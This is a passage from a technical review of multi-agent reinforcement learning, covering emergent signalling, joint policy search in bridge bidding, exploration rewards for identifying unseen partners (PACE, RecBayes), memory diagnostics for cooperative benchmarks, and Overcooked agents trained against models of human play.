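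Lőrincz and colleagues then gave agents access to each other's rewards, so each could work out what its partner would gain from changing. Most of these pairs learned to communicate even at high cost. But when both agents planned on the other adapting to them, they succeeded only about half the time, as one would expect if each agent picked one of the two possible codes and waited for the other to follow.

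A partner that does not learn can also help the other player learn. If a fixed listener already gives each signal its own response, the speaker only has to learn the code, but if the listener ignores the signals, communication is impossible to learn.

*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) reaches a similar result for evolving agents. When the listener guesses at random, all speakers do equally well, so selection can't favour one over another. Communication then starts only if both players have a lucky mutation at the same time. If the listener already responds differently to each signal, one lucky mutation in the speaker can be enough. With a mutation probability of 1 in 100 and two possible guesses, the double mutation is at least 200 times less likely than the single one.

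They also prove that communication must reach a minimum accuracy before it beats silence. Suppose that staying silent earns the pair a bonus $u$ and that there are $n$ equally likely states. A signalling strategy then beats the best silent one only if the guesses that follow a signal are right with probability above $u+1/n$. With two states and $u=0.1$, that threshold is 60%, so communication cannot develop through a series of tiny improvements.

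The proof assumes that the listener learns nothing from silence, which is not always true. If the speaker signals only in state 2 and the listener takes silence to mean state 1, the pair does better than the best silent pair once the listener acts on more than 10% of the signals. A threshold remains, but it can be much lower than the theorem suggests.

The proposed solution is to mix in useful signals from an outside source, which give the listener a reason to respond and which the speaker can then copy. In the experiments, two agents had to meet on a resource's square to collect it, and the resources sent out signals of their own. Some agents could copy those signals and others could not. When the agents evolved, seven of ten runs failed in each condition. Among the three remaining runs of each kind, copying had a clear effect.

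With reinforcement learning on a larger grid, agents that could copy one of the five resource signals finished with an average reward of 11.9, compared with 9.8 for agents that could copy none. This is weak evidence that copying helps, because rewards without copying varied widely (a standard deviation of 7.9). Agents that had only the resources' own signals started improving earliest but finished lowest, at 8.5. Cope and McBurney suggest that the best play depends on knowing whether a signal came from a resource or from the other agent.

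### Why games of pure conflict are different

Improving one player at a time is the basis of many successful game-playing programs. It works in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because these games have no bad equilibria. Suppose neither player can improve alone, and player 1 earns $v$. Since player 2 cannot lower this, player 1's policy guarantees at least $v$ against any opponent. No other policy can guarantee player 1 more, because player 1 cannot earn more than $v$ against player 2's current policy. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value.

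Players who keep responding to each other's latest policy may never reach that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, they cycle through the same three moves. Methods with a convergence guarantee also take account of the opponent's earlier policies.

With a shared reward, different equilibria can have different values. The signalling game has equilibria worth 1/2 and 1, and a player at the worse one cannot gain by changing strategy alone. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) compares this to a language convention, where it is a bad choice for one person alone to switch languages, even if the other person speaks the new one better.

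Hidden information also rules out the usual way of finding the best equilibrium. If the players take turns and see everything, one can start with the last move and work backwards, because the best last move doesn't depend on how the players got there. In the signalling game, the best guess after Y depends on when the speaker sends Y, and the best signal depends on how the listener will respond, so neither decision can be settled first. Finding the best joint policy in such games is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

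### Splitting up the value of a joint change

Joint Policy Search, the method of Tian and colleagues, looks for changes to several players' decisions at once. Re-evaluating the whole game for every combination of changes would be slow, so the method calculates how much each changed decision contributes to the total result.

Let $h$ be a complete state of the game, including what some players can't see. An information set $I$ contains all the states that the acting player can't tell apart, so a policy must act the same way in all of them. When the players switch from a joint policy $\sigma$ to a new one $\sigma'$, the policy-change density at $h$ is

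$$\rho(h)=\pi^{\sigma'}(h)\Big[\sum_a \sigma'(I,a)\,v^{\sigma}(ha)-v^{\sigma}(h)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^{\sigma'}(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ under the new policy, $v^{\sigma}(h)$ is the expected payoff from $h$ under the old policy, and $ha$ is the state that follows action $a$. The bracket is the gain from the new choice at $h$ if everyone plays the old policy afterwards. It is zero wherever the policy stays the same. Tian and colleagues prove that the densities add up to the exact change in the game's value:

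$$\bar v^{\sigma'}-\bar v^{\sigma}=\sum_{I\ \text{changed}}\ \sum_{h\in I}\rho(h)$$

In the proof, the old value of each intermediate state along a path through the game is added once, as the result of a move, and subtracted once, as the start of the next. These terms cancel, leaving the final payoff minus the old value at the start.

In the signalling game, let the old speaker always send X and the old listener always guess 1. The speaker can change by sending Y in state 2, and the listener by guessing 2 after Y. The densities are:

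| Who changes | Speaker's decision in state 2 | Listener's decision after Y | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listener only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The listener's new guess helps only if the speaker sends Y, so the formula uses the new policy's probability of reaching each state. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker, uses a similar quantity but weights it by the other players' old policies. The old speaker never sends Y, so at this point CFR assigns no value to a better guess after Y.

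If Y lowers the payoff by $c$ and X doesn't, the speaker's change has a density of $-c/2$. A method that improves one player at a time would reject this change, but a joint search accepts it when $c < 1$ because the total for both players' changes, $(1-c)/2$, is positive.

The search calculates the old policy's values and probabilities once. It then tries a new action at one information set, then at another that can follow it, and so on, adding up the densities as it goes. For $S$ states and $M$ combinations of changes, the computation grows with $S+M$ instead of $S\times M$. In the tests, the search ran 3 to 30 times faster than brute force.

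Making no change is always an option, with a gain of zero, so the search never lowers the shared payoff. It may still miss the best joint policy, because it can stop where every improvement requires a combination of changes that it does not try.

### Results in small games

Tian and colleagues tested the method on small two-player games with a shared reward. In the communication game, one player sends a secret number as a string of binary signals and the other guesses it. In simple bidding and mini-bridge, each player holds a private number and they take turns raising the bid. The final bid earns a reward only if the two numbers together are high enough for it. Mini-Hanabi is a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players exchange hints.

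The table shows average rewards. BAD (the Bayesian action decoder) models what players can infer from each other's actions. Actor-critic is an ordinary reinforcement learning method, trained here by self-play.

| Game | CFR | CFR, then joint search | BAD | Actor-critic | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, 3 signals | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Communication, 7 signals | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
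| Mini-Hanabi | 9.11 | 9.50 | 9.47 | 8.20 | 10 |
| Simple bidding, 16 numbers | 10.47 | 10.56 | 9.81 | 9.97 | 10.75 |
| Mini-bridge, largest version | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1.31 | 1.71 | 2.89 |

In the communication game, players often agree on codes for most of the numbers but have none for the rest. Neither player can introduce a missing code alone, but joint search fixes this every time. In the other games, joint search still falls short of the best known result on average, so it also gets stuck, though at better policies than improving one player at a time.

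Some randomness helps the search escape when it gets stuck. One version samples a few of the hidden states in each information set instead of checking them all. Sampling can make the policy worse, so Tian and colleagues kept the best result from 100 rounds of search. In Mini-Hanabi, sampling one state per information set reached the perfect score of 10, compared with 9.50 when the search checked every state.

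### Bridge bidding

Contract bridge is a card game between two teams of two. Each player holds 13 cards that the others can't see. In the bidding phase, the players take turns proposing how many tricks their team will win and which suit will be trumps, and each bid must be higher than the last. The final bid sets the target for the card play. A team gets a large bonus for reaching a high target and a penalty for missing it, so partners use low bids to tell each other about their cards. They have to agree beforehand on what those bids mean.

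Tournaments use a comparative score called International Match Points (IMPs). Two tables play the same deal, or board, with the teams' seats swapped, so luck in the cards largely cancels out. According to Tian and colleagues, an advantage of 0.1 IMPs per board is significant between programs, and about 1.5 separates a top professional team from an advanced amateur one. Researchers usually test against WBridge5, a program that has won several world computer championships. They also usually replace the card play with a solver that calculates the result of perfect play with all cards visible.

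Each of the other three players can hold any of about 635 billion hands, so a full search is impossible. Tian and colleagues started with an agent trained by self-play, then used a sampled search in a small share of its further training games. The search tried combinations of bids by a player and its partner, with simulated opponents bidding in between. The guarantee of no loss does not apply because the search relies on samples and the game has opponents.

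They compared several ways of continuing the training by playing the resulting agents against ten independently trained ones. More self-play scored 0.27 IMPs per board, a search over one player's bids scored 0.37, and joint search scored 0.66, each with a standard error of 0.11 to 0.13. But joint search scored 0.66 when it ran in 5% of games, while the one-player search ran in only 1%. At 1%, joint search scored 0.47, too close to 0.37 to show a clear difference.

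Against WBridge5, joint search scored +0.63 ± 0.22 over 1,000 boards, and the self-play agent it started from scored +0.29 ± 0.22. The previous best, by Gong, Jiang and Tian in 2019, was +0.41 ± 0.27 over 64 games. The improvement of 0.22 over that previous best is smaller than its standard error of about 0.35, so the bridge result supports joint search less strongly than the results on small games do.

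Two other experiments tested simpler explanations for why joint search works, using the score against an older bidding program. The first tested whether it is enough for partners to try new bids at the same time. Random joint exploration lowered the score from 2.99 to 2.43 or less. The second tested whether guessing the partner's cards better is enough to create a better bidding code. Training the agent to predict its partner's hand did not help, and it lowered the score to 2.53 when this task had the most weight.

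Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with WBridge5 is also somewhat unfair. Their agent invents its own bidding system, while WBridge5 follows human conventions and aims for good results in real card play. Bridge rules require players to explain their system to their opponents, but these experiments leave that out.

### Starting from a partner who already understands

Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, avoided the unresponsive listener by starting with a working code. They trained a network to imitate WBridge5 on a million deals, until it predicted 93.9% of the program's bids. They then improved the network by training one agent with the imitation of WBridge5 as its fixed partner and another with itself as partner. The table shows IMPs per deal, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07.

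| Partner during training | Score as WBridge5's partner | Score as a team of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed imitation of WBridge5 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Itself | +0.12 | +0.85 |

Each agent did best in the setting it trained for. Against a fixed partner, any new bid that the partner would misunderstand lowers the reward, so the agent learns to use the existing code better. When the partner changes too, the pair can improve the code. The agent that trained with itself also had more than three times as much training data, which may explain part of its advantage as a team.

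Changing both partners helps only if each one accounts for the other's change. Lockhart and colleagues describe this problem in GIB, an older bridge program that chose its bids by assuming its partner would follow fixed rules. If the rules were too cautious, both partners bid aggressively to compensate, and together they bid too high. Repeated training corrects this, because each new policy responds to a partner that has also become more aggressive.

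Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, also began with imitation, then used ordinary reinforcement learning against randomly chosen earlier versions of the agent. Without any joint search, the agent scored +1.24 ± 0.19 against WBridge5 over 1,000 boards. Their released model scores +0.88, according to *brl*, the project's code page.

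Without imitation, Kita and colleagues' agent could not beat WBridge5, even with twice as many training steps. The code page lists scores of −0.64 for learning from scratch and −0.56 for imitation alone, so neither stage was enough alone. This fits the signalling example, in which a speaker can improve only if the listener already responds. Starting from scratch evidently makes bridge harder to learn, but it can work. Tian and colleagues' agent and the 2019 agent both beat WBridge5 that way, and Kita and colleagues could not explain why they failed to reproduce the earlier result.

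Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used language models to write search algorithms for many games and rules of thumb for each one. In bridge, the resulting programs scored 10% to 16% against WBridge5, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The same search with a small self-play network scored about 5%. These are general-purpose systems with small networks, so their low scores don't show that specialised bridge agents have stopped improving.

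### When every agent learns through the same network

Training all the agents at once does not by itself produce a joint search. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained a single network, so every update changed all of them. But the training method scored each action by the reward of the agent that took it, and treated the neighbours' behaviour as part of the environment.

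In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets $1+D$ and the cooperator it exploits gets $-D$. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours. Weng and Lee varied $D$ and the amount of random exploration early in training, then measured cooperation after training. Cooperation fell as either increased. With more exploration, the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting also moved closer together, until they were nearly equal.

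Part of the problem is that agents can't see how far training has progressed. Four cooperating neighbours may reflect stable cooperation at one stage and random exploration at another. Weng and Lee therefore added the current exploration level and training progress to what each agent sees. With both, cooperation stayed steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. The exploration level alone helped at first but made things worse when exploration was high, and training progress alone helped only within a narrow range.

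Weng and Lee conclude that partial observability amplifies the collapse but is not its only cause. They also attribute it to the shared network, which has to fit conflicting experiences from agents in different situations. To test this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. With these separate networks, the largest $D$ at which the agents still cooperated fell at first as exploration increased and then partly recovered, whereas with one shared network it kept falling.

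However, the threshold for cooperation was 55% for the single network but only 15% for the groups, which cooperated much less to begin with. The experiment therefore suggests that sharing a network changes how agents respond to exploration, but it does not show that separate networks produce more cooperation.

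## Partners seen only part of the time: rewarding the agent for identifying them

In bridge bidding, both partners had to change their policies together. When the partner is fixed but out of view, the agent can solve the problem alone by going to look. However, ordinary training often fails to teach the agent to look.

In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a version of the cooking game Overcooked that poses this difficulty. A counter divides the kitchen into a left side, where the agent prepares dishes, and a right side, where its partner delivers them. Each partner prefers one of nine recipes and ignores any ingredient or dish that isn't part of that recipe. A wall blocks the view between the upper and lower halves of the kitchen, so the agent has to walk into the lower half to see what its partner does there. The agent plays five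 episodes in a row with the same partner and can remember all of them.

### Why task reward does not teach the agent to look

Walking into the lower half earns no reward in itself. It helps only if the agent then recognises the partner's preference and cooks the right dish, possibly in a later episode.

A simplified calculation shows how this discourages looking. Suppose that an uninformed agent picks the right recipe one time in nine, and that looking takes up the whole first episode. Let $v$ be the probability that the agent looks, and $q$ the probability, in each later episode, that it acts correctly on what it saw instead of guessing. The expected number of successes in five episodes is

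$$\frac59+v\left(\frac{32}{9}\,q-\frac19\right)$$

An untrained agent hasn't learned to use what it sees, so $q$ is close to zero and each look loses 1/9 of a success. Training therefore lowers $v$. But the agent can learn to use the information only in matches where it has looked, so if $v$ reaches zero first, $q$ never rises. Looking becomes worthwhile at $q=1/32$, and an agent that always looked and used the information perfectly would average 4 successes instead of 0.56. As in the signalling game, the benefit is a product of two behaviours that are useless separately, but here a single agent has to learn both.

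Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found the same exploration failure in a much simpler problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, the first of which always pays more than the average machine but less than the best one. Early in training, the agent can't reliably return to a good machine after finding it, so trying the others lowers its total reward, and it learns not to try them. RL², a standard method that trains a network with memory on the total reward over many episodes, earned a reward of 56 and did not improve with more training. Thompson sampling, a textbook rule that draws a plausible payoff for each machine based on the results so far and picks the highest, earned 123.

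Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, had called this a chicken-and-egg problem and proposed separate objectives for exploring and exploiting. Norman and Clune also separate the two. They train one policy to earn as much as possible and another to gather information, and they reward the second for what the first earns afterwards. The two policies together earned 128 on the slot machines.

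### A temporary reward for identifying the partner

Ma and colleagues' method, called PACE, keeps a single policy and adds a reward for identifying the partner. The policy relies on a context, which is the record of the agent's own observations and actions in all episodes with the current partner. An encoder compresses this record into a fixed number of values:

$$z=g\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1{T_n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}f(o_{n,t},a_{n,t})\right)$$

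Here $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks, $N$ is the number of episodes so far, and $T_n$ is the length of episode $n$. The encoder processes each observation-action pair $(o, a)$ separately, then averages the results within and across episodes. The policy chooses its next action based on the current observation and $z$.

Averaging lets the encoder handle a record of any length, but it discards the order of events. That would make it hard to distinguish tit-for-tat from a partner that cooperates equally often at random, unless each observation included the previous moves. Ma and colleagues also tried a transformer encoder, which can use the order, but it performed much worse. They suspect it overfitted the latest batch of training data.

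A further network, the identifier, takes $z$ and estimates how likely each member of the training pool is to be the current partner. The trainer knows the right answer, so the identifier and encoder can learn this as an ordinary classification task. The agent's reward at each step is then

$$r+c\,h_i(z)$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward, $h_i(z)$ is the probability that the identifier gives to the true partner $i$, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. If there are several co-players, the bonus is the average over all of them.

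The formula comes from the mutual information between the partner's identity $\psi$ and the context $C$, which measures how much the context reveals about the partner:

$$I(\psi;C)=H(\psi)+\mathbb{E}[\log P(\psi\mid C)]$$

The first term, the initial uncertainty about the partner, is constant for a given pool, so the agent can increase the total only by collecting evidence that makes the true partner more probable. Ma and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward instead of its logarithm, because the probability stays between 0 and 1.

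Overcooked has 18 training partners, so without evidence the identifier gives the true partner a probability of about 1/18. At the starting weight of $c = 0.2$, the bonus is therefore about 0.01 per step, rising to 0.2 when that probability reaches 1. Fifty steps at 0.2 add 10 points, as much as serving a dish. The weight falls steadily to zero over the first 25 million of 30 million training steps. By then the agent should have learned to use what it sees, so the reward from serving dishes should be enough to make looking at the partner worthwhile.

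The bonus is absent at test time because calculating it requires the partner's true identity, which the agent is trying to find out. A new partner isn't in the identifier's list. The agent also doesn't need the bonus then, since a reward only matters while training is changing the policy.

The agent also does not need to know exactly which partner it has. With 18 partners and nine recipes, some partners must share a recipe and differ only in how they move around the kitchen, but the agent earns a bonus for telling them apart. Liu and colleagues criticised earlier exploration objectives for encouraging agents to gather information irrelevant to the task, and designed their own to recover only the relevant information.

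### Results in three games

Ma and colleagues also tested PACE in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card and can bet or pass. The agent sees the opponent's card only if neither player folds. It plays 100 hands against each opponent. An opponent's policy consists of the probability that it bluffs with the lowest card and the probability that it calls a bet with the middle one. The agent trains against 40 opponents and is tested against 10 new ones, but only six best responses are needed to cover every possible opponent.

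In the third game, the agent and another predator chase two prey. They earn more when each prey has a predator nearby, so the agent should find out which prey its partner prefers and follow the other. The agent sees only a small area around itself, except while it touches one of four watchtowers, which earns no reward. During testing, the prey follow routes that did not appear in training.

The comparison included five other learners:

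- A plain recurrent agent remembers earlier episodes but has no extra training task.
- LIAM learns to predict what the co-player observes and does, and LIAMX adds memory of earlier episodes.
- LILI learns to predict rewards and observations, using the previous episode as context.
- GSCU switches between exploiting a model of the co-player and playing a safe, fixed policy. Unlike PACE, it needs the co-player's observations and actions after each episode.

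The oracle plays a separate best response to each test co-player.

| Agent | Kuhn poker, reward per hand | Overcooked, success rate | Predator and prey, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.077 | 1.00 | −2.82 |
| PACE | 0.047 | 0.55 | −3.93 |
| LIAMX | 0.027 | 0.10 | −4.34 |
| LIAM | 0.024 | 0.05 | −4.62 |
| LILI | 0.025 | 0.09 | −4.71 |
| Plain recurrent agent | 0.012 | 0.11 | −4.73 |
| GSCU | −0.041 | 0.10 | −4.72 |

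PACE did best in all three games, although a clear best-response gap remained in each. Its advantage was largest in Overcooked, where the other learners succeeded about as often as an agent that always cooked the same dish. An agent that tried a new recipe in each episode and kept the first one that worked would average 1/3, provided it could tell when its partner had accepted a dish. The other learners therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about their partners, even from failure. GSCU's extra information did not help because GSCU rarely cooked the preferred dish, so it mostly saw its partner standing still and had little to learn from.

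The evidence that PACE explores is weaker in poker. During the first ten hands, both players ended up showing their cards 64% of the time with PACE, compared with a steady 60% with LILI.

### Removing the identification reward

The most informative test removed parts of PACE in Overcooked. Removing the identification reward, while still training the encoder on the identification task, lowered the success rate from 0.55 to 0.17. Removing the task as well lowered it to 0.14. The full agent visited the lower half of the kitchen about once in five episodes. The reduced versions stopped going there early in training, so even the one trained to recognise partners didn't collect the evidence it needed to do so.

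The effect of the bonus also depends on the discount factor, because the agent has to walk some distance before the bonus rises. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward 50 steps away is discounted to 0.5% of its value, and the agent never learned to explore even with the bonus. At $\gamma=0.99$, the setting used in the main experiments, the same reward keeps 61% of its value. At $\gamma=0.999$, the agent still explored, but training became unstable.

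The right amount of exploration depends on how long the match lasts. In Kuhn poker, PACE agents trained on 20-hand matches earned the most over the first 20 hands. Over 150 hands, they averaged 0.046 per hand, while agents trained on 150-hand matches averaged 0.053.

### How new the test partners were

In Overcooked, the test partners were new policies, but their preferences came from the same nine recipes as in training. Ma and colleagues varied how many recipes appeared in training while keeping the number of partners at 18. With two, four and six recipes, the success rates were 0.19, 0.39 and 0.49. If the test partners' preferences were spread evenly across the nine recipes, an agent that served its training recipes perfectly and no others would score 0.22, 0.44 and 0.67. PACE's rates were all lower, so they provide no evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar preference.

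In 54 matches with ten human participants, PACE succeeded in 50% of episodes and LIAMX in 7%. PACE also coped with a partner that changed halfway through ten episodes, succeeding 44% of the time, but it relied on a hand-written rule that erases the context when results drop sharply.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, got a much worse result when they added PACE's identifier and reward to another adaptive agent. Over five Overcooked layouts with unfamiliar partners, the combination earned on average 24% of the best-response return, compared with 29% for the same agent without the additions and 44% for a simpler agent trained with varied partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compressed context was misleading for new partners and that training the encoder, identifier and policy together was unstable. Their agents received the current state of the kitchen as input, so they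 had less reason to go and look at what the partner was doing. The result therefore casts doubt on PACE's way of representing partners more than on rewarding exploration when the partner is out of view.

Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied a competitive game with restricted vision and also found that the benefit depends on the new opponent. Inferring the opponent's goals helped against an unfamiliar foraging opponent, but in scenarios where training had gone well, the advantage disappeared against a tracking adversary.

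### RecBayes: recognising a known team

Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, studied an agent that replaces one member of an existing team. It has met every possible team before, but doesn't know which one it has joined or which version of the task the team is performing. For each combination of team and task, RecBayes learns a separate best-response policy and stores labelled records of the agent's own actions and observations. It then trains a recurrent network to estimate from such a record which combination $k$ it comes from. During play, the agent mixes the stored policies according to these estimates:

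$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{k}\hat p(k\mid h)\,\pi^{k}(a\mid h)$$

where $h$ is the agent's history and $\hat p(k\mid h)$ is the estimated probability of combination $k$.

The network replaces an exact Bayesian update, which would need the transition and observation probabilities for every combination. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used tables of these probabilities and handled at most about 4,800 states, while RecBayes handled 970,200.

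Mixing the stored policies also avoids the hard problem of finding a best response to the whole list of possible teams, but the mixture doesn't explore on purpose. Each stored policy learned with one known team, so it never had to identify its team. In Ma and colleagues' kitchen, nine such specialists would each start cooking their own dish, and a mixture of them would have no reason to visit the lower half. RecBayes therefore depends on the agent happening to see useful evidence while it works.

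| | PACE | RecBayes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the training partners | Yes | Yes |
| Full state of the environment | Never | Never |
| Record of the partners' actions | Never | Never |
| Policies to train | One for the whole pool | One for each known team and task |
| Reward for exploring | During training only | None |
| Partners at test time | New, but similar to the pool | Already known |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe RecBayes as the first method, to their knowledge, that identifies teams without ever needing the full state or the teammates' actions. PACE doesn't seem to need them either, since its networks use only the labels and the agent's own observations and actions. For both methods, the labels are the main information available in training but not at test time.

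Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in two grid games, food collection and prey hunting. The agent could see only the five-by-five area around it. Teams followed one of three strategies, and tasks differed in which side each member had to approach a target from. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the teammate the agent replaced got 1. One version of RecBayes scored above 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings, and another did so in 11.

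The random policy is so slow that large losses look small on this scale. In the larger hunting game with an unknown task, one version scored 0.85 but took 79 steps on average, compared with 18 for an agent trained with the same algorithm and told the task, and 458 for the random policy. RecBayes came much closer to the informed agents when only the team was unknown.

Recognising known teams is also easier than adapting to new ones. Wang and colleagues tested an older method, PLASTIC, with unfamiliar partners in one Overcooked layout. PLASTIC uses Bayesian beliefs to choose among stored best responses. It scored 19, compared with 41 for the simpler agent trained with varied partners.

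### Do the benchmarks require memory at all?

An agent can succeed in a game with hidden information without inferring any of it, if the current observation is enough to act on. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked whether this happens in 37 scenarios from popular cooperative benchmarks. They trained agents with and without memory using two standard algorithms, with ten runs for each setting, and applied six diagnostics.

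The first is the difference in reward between agents with and without memory. The others use mutual information, where $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ measures how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $Z$ does. Below, $O$ is an agent's current observation, $A$ its action, $H$ its history and $\tau$ its record of past observations and actions. The indices $i$ and $j$ refer to two teammates.

| Diagnostic | Quantity | What a high value indicates |
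|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | Reward with memory minus reward without | Memory improves results |
| History relevance | $I(H;A\mid O)$ | The agent's actions depend on its past |
| Observation relevance | $I(O;A)$ | The current observation largely predicts the action |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau_i,O_i;A_j\mid\tau_j,O_j)$ | One agent's private information helps predict a teammate's action |
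| Action coupling | $I(A_i;A_j\mid O_i,O_j)$ | Teammates coordinate at the same moment |
| Directed information | $I(\tau_i;A_j\mid\tau_j)$, averaged over time | One agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action |

Estimates of mutual information can be positive by chance, so Tessera and colleagues compared them with estimates from the same data after shuffling the actions in time. They counted memory as useful only if it significantly raised the reward and the agent's actions depended on its history.

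| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information matters | Same-moment coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, simple movement and signalling tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1, team combat | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax, robots with several controllers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
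| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved results in only 16. The criterion for the last three columns is lenient, because a scenario counts if any agent under any training method passes the test. Even so, the private information measure detected a known difference between the two versions of Overcooked. The first hides nothing, while the second was designed to give teammates different information.

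Memory may help in a task even when the measured memory gap is zero, because agents may not have learned to use it well. In one MaBrax task, agents with memory earned about 1,000 points less than agents without it. An agent can always ignore its memory, so this loss must come from training. Tessera and colleagues likewise attribute the Hanabi result to their algorithms' failure to use memory well, and stress that the diagnostics measure trained agents, not games.

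In the walled kitchen, the plain recurrent agent succeeded 11% of the time, and an agent without memory would probably have done about as well. The memory test would then have found no benefit from memory, even though PACE reached 55% by remembering what it saw. The audit also trained teammates together, so its agents never had to find out which partner they had. Even if memory doesn't help an agent with a familiar partner, the agent could still need it in the same scenario when the partner comes from a pool.

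Claims of success under partial observability therefore need a comparison with an agent that can't use the hidden information. Ma and colleagues provide something close to this, since their agent failed when it stopped visiting the lower half of the kitchen. Ribeiro and colleagues compare RecBayes with the original teammate, a random policy, and agents that already know the team and task, but not with a single policy trained on all the teams without a classifier. If one policy works well with all three team strategies, an agent could score highly without identifying its team.

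## Overcooked and Hanabi: best responses to models of human players

When a team scores badly, the agent may be at fault, or its partner may not allow a better score. The best response to that partner can separate these cases because its score is the highest any agent could get with them. In small card games, a program can calculate the best response exactly. In larger games, researchers have to train it, which takes millions of moves, far more than a person can play, so they train a model of human play and learn a best response to the model.

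### Overcooked with a simulated person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test this approach. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or use whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps, and both players see the whole kitchen. There are five kitchens, or layouts:

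- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for different jobs.
- In Coordination Ring, the players must go round a narrow loop without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone, so they have to pass items across a counter.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

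For each layout, Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games between people recruited online. They split these games into two sets and trained an imitation model on each. An imitation model is a network that predicts what a person would do in a given situation. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing.

They then trained an agent to score as high as possible with the training model. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in small populations whose members played with each other. The self-play and population agents scored very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the human proxy, and struggled to match a plain imitation model there. The best response to the training model scored higher with the proxy than either type of agent.

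Self-play had made the agents too specialised. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, so they waited for a soup from that pot while their partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, their strategy usually depended on everyone moving in one direction, so they kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

### What the gap to the gold standard measures

Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the human proxy itself. They called its score the "gold standard", since this agent had practised with the very partner it would meet in the test. Let $B$ be the training model, $H$ the human proxy and $\mathrm{BR}(\cdot)$ the best response to each. If $u$ is the team's expected score, the gap is

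$$u(\mathrm{BR}(H),H)-u(\mathrm{BR}(B),H)$$

This is the best-response gap of an agent trained to play with $B$ but paired with $H$, or how much the team loses because the agent learned from a slightly wrong model. The gold standard was lower than the score of two self-play agents playing together, because the proxy's mistakes limit the score any partner can reach with it.

Both best responses come from reinforcement learning, so the gap also depends on how well each training run went. If the gold-standard agent misses a better policy, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

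Carroll and colleagues largely avoided this problem in two layouts by using a planning program to calculate a nearly optimal response to a known partner. The program played well with the proxy when it planned for that exact proxy. When it planned for the training model but met the proxy, the two often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. This happened because the program had the wrong model of its partner and because neither player made random moves, which kept the calculation manageable but removed something that might have freed them. Exploration wasn't the cause, since the program knew exactly how its assumed partner would react.

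The gap can't show how much an agent would lose with real people. The two imitation models learned from the same pool of players, with the same network design, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Unlike people, they also don't learn during a game.

Carroll and colleagues therefore ran a study with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The best response to the human model scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three layouts, and about the same as the better of the two in the others. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population agents), but weaker than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do.

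The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 of the 300 games, mostly because the participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

### Starting in self-play

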